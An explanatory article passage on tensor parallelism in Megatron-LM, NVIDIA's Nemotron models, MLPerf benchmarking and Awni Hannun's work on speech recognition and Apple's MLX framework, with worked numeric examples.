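| Its part of *XA* | (3, −1) | (−4, 2) |
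| After *f* | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Rows of *B* | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Partial result | (3, 6) | (2, 6) |

The all-reduce adds (3, 6) and (2, 6) to get (5, 12), the right answer.

Cutting *A* by columns lets the GPUs apply *f* without first stopping to add up their results. If they split *A* by rows instead, GPU 1 would get (1, −1, 2, 0) and GPU 2 would get (2, 0, −6, 2), and only the sum of the two equals *XA*. If each applied *f* to its own part before adding, the total would be (3, 0, 2, 2), which is wrong in the third place. They would have to stop and add up their results before applying *f*, and again at the end of the block.

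Attention is even easier to split, because a Transformer already divides it into "heads" that work independently. Each GPU takes some of the heads and the matching rows of the matrix that combines their outputs, and one all-reduce then adds up the GPUs' results. So a layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass, one for each part, and two more in the backward pass, when training computes the gradients.

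The team looked for other ways to avoid sending data between GPUs. In Megatron-LM, each GPU calculates scores for part of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The GPUs work out the loss from their own shares of the scores and exchange only a few numbers for each position in the text, instead of a score for every token. They also all repeat some small calculations, because this is quicker than having one GPU do them and send the results to the others.

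Tensor parallelism still needs very fast connections, because the GPUs have to wait for each other several times in every layer instead of once per training step.

### The 8.3-billion-parameter model

Shoeybi's team trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the largest GPT-2, on 512 GPUs. They divided the GPUs into 64 groups of eight. Each group held one copy of the model, split across its eight GPUs (tensor parallelism), and processed a different part of the training text (data parallelism).

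The system sustained 15.1 petaflops, or 15.1 quadrillion calculations per second. As a baseline, the team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, which ran at 39 teraflops (trillion calculations per second). At that speed, 512 GPUs would reach about 20 petaflops, so the full system had a scaling efficiency of 76%. The baseline used only 30% of the GPU's theoretical maximum, so the full system used about 23%.

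On WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the model had a perplexity of 10.8, compared with the previous best of 15.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model chooses between at each point. The team also enlarged BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, but larger versions did worse until the team rearranged some of the connections inside each layer.

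Five of Megatron-LM's six authors had worked at Baidu, though they built it at NVIDIA with NVIDIA's computers. Jared Casper, Patrick LeGresley and Catanzaro had co-written Deep Speech 2 with Amodei and colleagues. Mohammad Shoeybi co-wrote *Deep Voice* (Arık, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2017), which describes the lab's text-to-speech system, and Patwary co-wrote the 2017 scaling study. The sixth, Raul Puri, is on none of these author lists.

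### Who used Megatron, and what were the alternatives?

Google researchers had already published a way to split matrices across processors in 2018. Their language, Mesh-TensorFlow, let programmers specify how to divide such calculations. Shoeybi and colleagues write that they used "similar insights" in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. They contributed a simpler method, which needed only a few changes to ordinary PyTorch code instead of the separate compiler that Mesh-TensorFlow required.

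Microsoft's DeepSpeed, released in 2020, saves memory in another way. It keeps data parallelism, but each GPU stores only a share of the gradients and of the values Adam keeps for each parameter. DeepSpeed works well with Megatron's tensor parallelism, and many groups combined the two. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, did so for GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, as did BigScience, an international collaboration, for its 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. Meta used Megatron's tensor parallelism to train OPT-175B the same year.

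In 2021 NVIDIA combined tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers on different GPUs, and ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs at 502 petaflops. This was a speed test, and NVIDIA did not train the model to completion. Later that year NVIDIA and Microsoft announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a finished model with 530 billion parameters. Patwary was second author of its paper. The companies trained it on only about 270 billion tokens, half a token per parameter, and DeepMind's Chinchilla results the following spring implied that it was far too big for that amount of data.

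Megatron's code has outlasted these models. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Catanzaro for Interconnects and trains open models himself, said it used to be known as very hard to use. By January 2026 he was hearing "just use Megatron" from people founding language-model start-ups, though he didn't name any. Catanzaro agreed about the difficulty and said four NVIDIA teams now share the work of maintaining it. Megatron saved these groups from writing difficult software themselves, though without it they would probably have found another way to train large models, since Google and Microsoft had working methods.

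### Nemotron, and why NVIDIA gives it away

Big Technology dates NVIDIA's own language-model effort to 2021, two years after the release of Megatron-LM. The models are now called Nemotron, and their numbers don't follow the order of release. NVIDIA released a Nemotron-4 with 340 billion parameters in 2024, then started a new Nemotron 3 series in December 2025. Martindale (2026) reported in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* that a new Nemotron 4 followed in December 2026.

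The first model of the 2025 series, Nemotron 3 Nano, has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about 3.2 billion for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few parts of the network. NVIDIA trained it on 25 trillion tokens, or nearly 800 per parameter, about forty times the ratio in the Chinchilla recipe. The larger Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token, according to NVIDIA's *Sparse Attention Still Has a Dense Problem*.

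NVIDIA pretrained Ultra in a 4-bit format, a quarter the width of the one Narang's team used in 2017. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the format gives each small group of numbers its own scale factor. Catanzaro told Interconnects that much of the Nemotron staff works on problems like this.

Catanzaro is one of three vice presidents in charge of Nemotron, with Jonathan Cohen and Kari Briski. In January 2026 about 500 people worked on it more or less full-time. Separate teams, each with its own GPUs, had previously built overlapping models and datasets. Catanzaro considered forbidding AI papers that were not part of Nemotron, but decided this would only cause resentment. The leaders instead divided the project into about twenty areas, put one person in charge of each, and opened discussions to anyone in the company who wanted to help. Patwary's role is less clear, though he co-wrote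 NVIDIA's 2024 paper on a 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model.

Other people from the lab have also worked on Nemotron. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The team trained the models on one subject at a time, because subjects such as mathematics and coding differ a lot in how long answers are and how quickly a computer can check them. Three of the 12 authors, Catanzaro, Shoeybi and Wei Ping, came from the Baidu lab. Ping led the project at NVIDIA and had earlier co-written *Deep Voice 2* (Arık, Diamos and colleagues, 2017). All three also co-wrote a sequel, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

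There is an unconfirmed report that Nemotron-Cascade won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference. The conference opens in Sydney on December 6, according to NeurIPS (2026).

NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron models along with training data and recipes, according to its *LLM Info*. Catanzaro openly says this work serves NVIDIA's own interests. He told Interconnects that NVIDIA has to decide years ahead which calculations its chips should speed up, and that customers such as Meta keep their most useful findings secret, so NVIDIA trains large models to find out for itself.

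That explains why NVIDIA builds the models, and Catanzaro's other reason explains why it gives them away: the more people build things with AI, the more computers NVIDIA can sell. Bill Wong, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, similarly argued in The Daily Upside's *Nvidia makes its latest show of support for open source AI* that companies spending less on software have more left for hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily copy this strategy, because they make their money from the models themselves.

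## What did Diamos and Hannun build after the lab?

Greg Diamos helped found MLPerf, a family of public benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. The benchmarks made it possible to compare the huge systems that train large models. Awni Hannun continued his speech-recognition work at Facebook, then moved to Apple, where he helped create MLX, free software for running and training models on Apple's chips. MLX lets people use large models without a data centre.

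### From DeepBench to MLPerf

MLPerf grew partly out of DeepBench, a benchmark the lab released in September 2016 to show chip makers what to speed up. At the time, the lab's researchers trained models on only as much data as their computers could process in a few months. Joosting, in *Baidu releases AI benchmark*, quotes Diamos as saying they could make use of chips at least 100 times faster.

DeepBench separately times the basic operations of training, including matrix multiplication, all-reduce and convolution, which slides a small pattern detector across an image or a sound. In the first results, a chip's speed varied widely with the job. On one NVIDIA graphics card, a convolution for face recognition ran at 10.55 teraflops and a recurrent layer for speech at 1.14. Two matrix multiplications from speech recognition ran at 5.94 teraflops with 7,860 rows and 3.02 with 2,560.

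An NVIDIA executive promptly announced the results showed that his company's chips were the best. Diamos told Joosting he cared little about small differences between NVIDIA and Intel, and wanted both to be ten times faster.

But DeepBench cannot measure how long a whole model takes to train, as Narang (2016) said when he announced it in *DeepBench*. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that this matters because some shortcuts make every operation faster but leave the model less accurate, while others make the model need more training. The loss of accuracy may only appear late in training. As an example of the extra training, a standard image network needed around 64 passes through its data with batches of about 4,000 pictures, but could need more than 80 with batches of 16,000, which added 30% to the computation.

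Suppose the larger batches let a system process pictures twice as fast. Training then takes 1.3 / 2 = 0.65 times as long as before, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast. MLPerf avoids this problem by measuring how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality.

That idea came from DAWNBench, a Stanford competition, not from DeepBench. Slides hosted by BenchCouncil, a benchmarking organisation, describe how MLPerf's founders brought together the makers of both, and of benchmarks at Google and Harvard. So Baidu contributed people and experience more than the method. Researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley held the first meetings in February 2018, according to MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles*.

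Diamos was still at Baidu, where he led the lab's computer systems research. In May 2018 Patterson, Diamos and colleagues (2018) presented the project at a conference, in a talk called *MLPerf*. A month later, *A Benchmark for Machine Learning from an Academic/Industry Cooperative* (Goyal, Narang and colleagues, 2018) listed three contributors from Baidu: Siddharth Goyal, Sharan Narang and Diamos. The 2019 paper has 37 authors, and the first eight look like a lead group. Peter Mattson of Google is first, and the other seven are in alphabetical order, with Diamos fourth overall. Diamos can fairly be called one of MLPerf's many founders.

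In December 2020 the organisers turned MLPerf into MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with more than 30 founding members. Its first board included people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and NVIDIA, according to Kalray (2020), a French chip maker and founding member. So some companies that compete in the benchmark also help to run it.

### How one test works

In MLPerf's original image test, a company trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on 1.28 million labelled pictures. The network had to name the main object in at least 74.9% of 50,000 other pictures. The clock started when the system first accessed the data and stopped when the network reached that accuracy.

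The organisers excluded some preparation from the timing, including up to 20 minutes of model setup. The largest systems finished some tests within minutes, so preparation that adds little to the length of a real training run could have taken up much of the measured time.

Luck also affects the result, because training starts from random parameters. For image tests, companies had to submit five runs, and the organisers dropped the fastest and slowest and averaged the other three. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* puts the remaining uncertainty at very roughly 2.5% for image tests and 5% for the others, so a lead of one or two per cent could easily be chance.

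Companies can enter two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains mathematically the same model and may change only a few settings, such as the batch size, which makes this division better for comparing computers. In the open division, companies must use the same data and quality measure but can change the model and how they train it.

### From a small Go board to 671 billion parameters

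In the July 2019 round, Intel trained MiniGo in 14.43 minutes on 32 machines with ordinary processors, according to AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019). MiniGo learns the board game Go by playing against itself on a reduced 9 × 9 board. The November 2026 round also included reinforcement learning, but on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters. The training took 10.44 minutes on 1,024 of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin GPUs, according to NVIDIA (2026).

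The largest model in the 2026 rounds is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. In November, 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs finished its test in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300s, the previous generation. The test covers only a tiny part of full training. It used about 70 GPU-hours, while DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million for the original model.

The results are more useful for showing how well GPUs work together. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs cut the time from 16 minutes to about four. The system therefore lost almost no speed to communication between GPUs. Much larger systems lose more. In June, NVIDIA needed 2.02 minutes with 8,192 GB300s, which was four times as fast as the 8.03-minute run but used eight times as many GPUs, though the software changed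 between the two rounds. Anyone planning a large training run needs figures like these, and before MLPerf there was no standard way to get them from competing companies.

### Can companies game it?

Companies choose which tests to enter, so they can skip any that would make them look bad. In November 2026 NVIDIA was the only company with results on all seven tests, and 80% of closed-division entries ran on its hardware. Mattson and colleagues reply that companies can have innocent reasons to skip a test, since some chips suit only certain tasks and some models won't train with the huge batches that the largest systems need. Partly for this reason, MLPerf publishes no overall score. That is sensible, but a buyer still can't tell whether a company had an innocent reason for skipping a test. At least more companies take part now. The first round had three submitters and the second had five,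 according to HPCwire, while the June 2026 round had 24.

Another worry is that engineers tune their systems for the test. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) looked at whether teams, by trying many settings, had fitted their models to the data used to check them. Models tuned for speed did nearly as well on new data as ordinary ones.

MLPerf's rules also limit tuning. Companies must publish their code, and competitors review each other's entries before the results come out. A company can adopt a rival's settings during the review and resubmit, so a small team that can't try thousands of combinations is at less of a disadvantage.

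Some tuning is useful anyway. The best results for 16-chip systems improved by an average of 1.3 times between the first two rounds, on unchanged hardware and despite higher quality targets. Mattson and colleagues believe that much of this improvement reached ordinary users through better software, but they did not measure how much.

Cost and coverage are harder to reconcile, since each extra test makes the benchmark more expensive to enter. *AIBench Training* (2020) warns that relying on a few tests, as MLPerf does, can lead to misleading conclusions. It introduces a broader suite and a subset that costs 64% less to run. AIBench comes from BenchCouncil and competes with MLPerf, but the criticism is reasonable.

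MLCommons has since replaced all seven of the original tests, and five of the seven in the November 2026 round use language models. MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026), a press release on the June round, describes a test based on OpenAI's 21-billion-parameter GPT-OSS 20B. The test runs on one machine with eight GPUs and covers only a short stretch of training, so taking part costs less, but a small company still can't compete for the fastest times on the largest models.

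MLCommons now measures AI safety as well as speed. Its *Better AI for Everyone* lists AILuminate, a safety benchmark released in December 2024, among the organization's projects. AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm.

### Diamos bets on AMD

By the time the MLPerf paper came out, Diamos worked at Landing AI, one of Andrew Ng's companies. He later founded Lamini with Sharon Zhou and became its chief technology officer. Lamini helped companies adapt language models using their own data. It ran on AMD's GPUs at a time when customers were waiting 52 weeks for NVIDIA's best chip, according to Futurum Group's *How Lamini Optimized LLM Finetuning System on AMD GPUs*. When DeepBench came out in 2016, Diamos had told Joosting that he would like to see results for AMD's GPUs.

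In 2025 AMD hired Zhou and other members of the Lamini team. CRN's *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini* describes Diamos as a former AMD fellow, a senior technical rank, so he had apparently worked there before. It is unclear whether he returned with the others.

Diamos has since joined RelationalAI, which makes AI software for business data, as a distinguished engineer. An undated speaker biography that was online in April 2026, MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, gives this job and names him as the architect of ScalarLM, open software for training and running language models. AMD's *From Open Telco to What's Next* (2026), which announces a talk that July, credits ScalarLM to TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD's chips, and says developers have used the software to build models for telecoms companies. ScalarLM builds on Megatron-LM, which Diamos's former colleagues developed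 at NVIDIA, so he is now adapting their software for chips made by AMD, an NVIDIA rival.

### Hannun's speech research at Facebook

After his doctorate, Hannun joined Facebook AI Research, where he worked with Ronan Collobert on wav2letter++, a fast open-source program for training speech recognisers. In 2019 they and two colleagues published a network that needs far fewer parameters than an ordinary convolutional one.

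If a network represents each moment of sound with 800 numbers, 10 for each of 80 frequency bands, an ordinary convolution spanning 21 moments connects every number to every other, which takes 800 × 800 × 21, or about 13.4 million parameters. Hannun's team split the convolution into two steps. The first applies the same small detector across time in every band, which takes only 10 × 10 × 21 = 2,100 parameters. The second mixes the 800 numbers within each moment, using two matrices with 1.28 million parameters in total. On the noisier half of a standard test of read English, the network made over 22% fewer errors than the best earlier system of its type.

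Hannun also returned to a problem from Deep Speech. Researchers who wanted to change CTC's rules for the timing of letters had to derive new gradient formulas by hand. In *Differentiable Weighted Finite-State Transducers* (2020), Hannun and three colleagues presented software that represents the allowed timings as a graph, a network of points and arrows. Researchers can change the rules by editing the graph, and the software computes the gradients.

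Hannun also spent some time at AI Fund, the firm through which Ng starts AI companies, and worked at Zoom before joining Apple.

### How MLX works

Apple released MLX in December 2023. A poster in the forum thread *New ML framework from Apple called MLX* calls Hannun the project lead. The project credits Hannun, Collobert, Jagrit Digani and Angelos Katharopoulos equally for the initial version.

In most computers with a powerful GPU, the GPU has its own memory, and programs must copy data there before the GPU can use it. Apple's chips have unified memory, a single pool shared by the main processor and the GPU. MLX uses this to let a programmer run one step on the GPU and the next on the main processor without copying anything.

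MLX also uses lazy evaluation, which means that it puts off calculations until something needs the result. This short program has one parameter, *w*, and tries to make 3*w* equal 6:

```python
import mlx.core as mx

def loss(w):
    return (3 * w - 6) ** 2

gradient = mx.grad(loss)
w = mx.array(1.0)
w = w - 0.05 * gradient(w)
print(w)   # 1.9
```

`mx.grad` is a function transformation, which means it takes one function and returns another. Here it takes the loss and returns its gradient, 6(3*w* − 6), which is −18 when *w* is 1. The next-to-last line takes one training step, which moves *w* to 1 + 0.05 × 18 = 1.9 and reduces the loss from 9 to 0.09. MLX only records the operations on that line, though, and does the arithmetic when `print` runs.

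Lazy evaluation can halve the peak memory a program needs to load a model. Programs often create a model with random 32-bit parameters and then replace them with trained 16-bit ones from a file. MLX never calculates the random values. Other transformations make a function work on many inputs at once, or merge several small steps into one.

### A trillion parameters on two desktop computers

To run a large model, a computer needs enough memory to hold it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers and 35 when stored as 4-bit numbers, while a gaming graphics card typically has no more than 32. In 2025 Apple sold the Mac Studio, a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of unified memory.

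The other limit is bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read its memory. To produce each new token, the chip has to read every parameter that the model uses for it. For bandwidth *B*, number of parameters used *P* and bytes per parameter *b*,

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{B}{P \times b}$$

In November 2025 Hannun reported on X that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, ran on two Mac Studios at about 15 tokens a second. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the model was larger than that because some parts used 16 bits. It did not fit on one Mac, so each Mac ran some of the layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism.

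Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts that uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token, which take up at least 16 gigabytes. The Mac Studio's memory bandwidth was 819 gigabytes per second, so the upper limit was about 51 tokens a second. Adding the second Mac did not raise this limit, because only one worked at a time. The 16-bit parts and other overheads probably explain much of the gap between 51 and 15 tokens a second. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the limit would have been under two tokens a second.

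Fifteen tokens a second is faster than most people read, so one person could comfortably use a model of this size at home, on equipment that cost about as much as a car. Data centres still produce tokens far more cheaply, because they can read each parameter once and use it for many customers at the same time. MLX has also spread beyond Apple's hardware. Exceeds AI, which tracks programmers' contributions, describes Hannun's work to make MLX give consistent results on Apple and NVIDIA GPUs.

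### Is Hannun still at Apple?

Apple nearly lost the whole MLX team in 2025. MacTech's *Tom Gunter, one of Apple's senior large language model researchers* (2025), citing AppleInsider, reported that the engineers had threatened to quit and that Apple made counter-offers to keep them. The report named none of them, so it is unclear whether Hannun was among them.

His Hugging Face profile shows that he was still active on MLX around February 2026, when he updated an MLX version of a Chinese language model. But MLX is open to outside contributors, so he could have done this while working for any employer, and whether he is still at Apple is unconfirmed.
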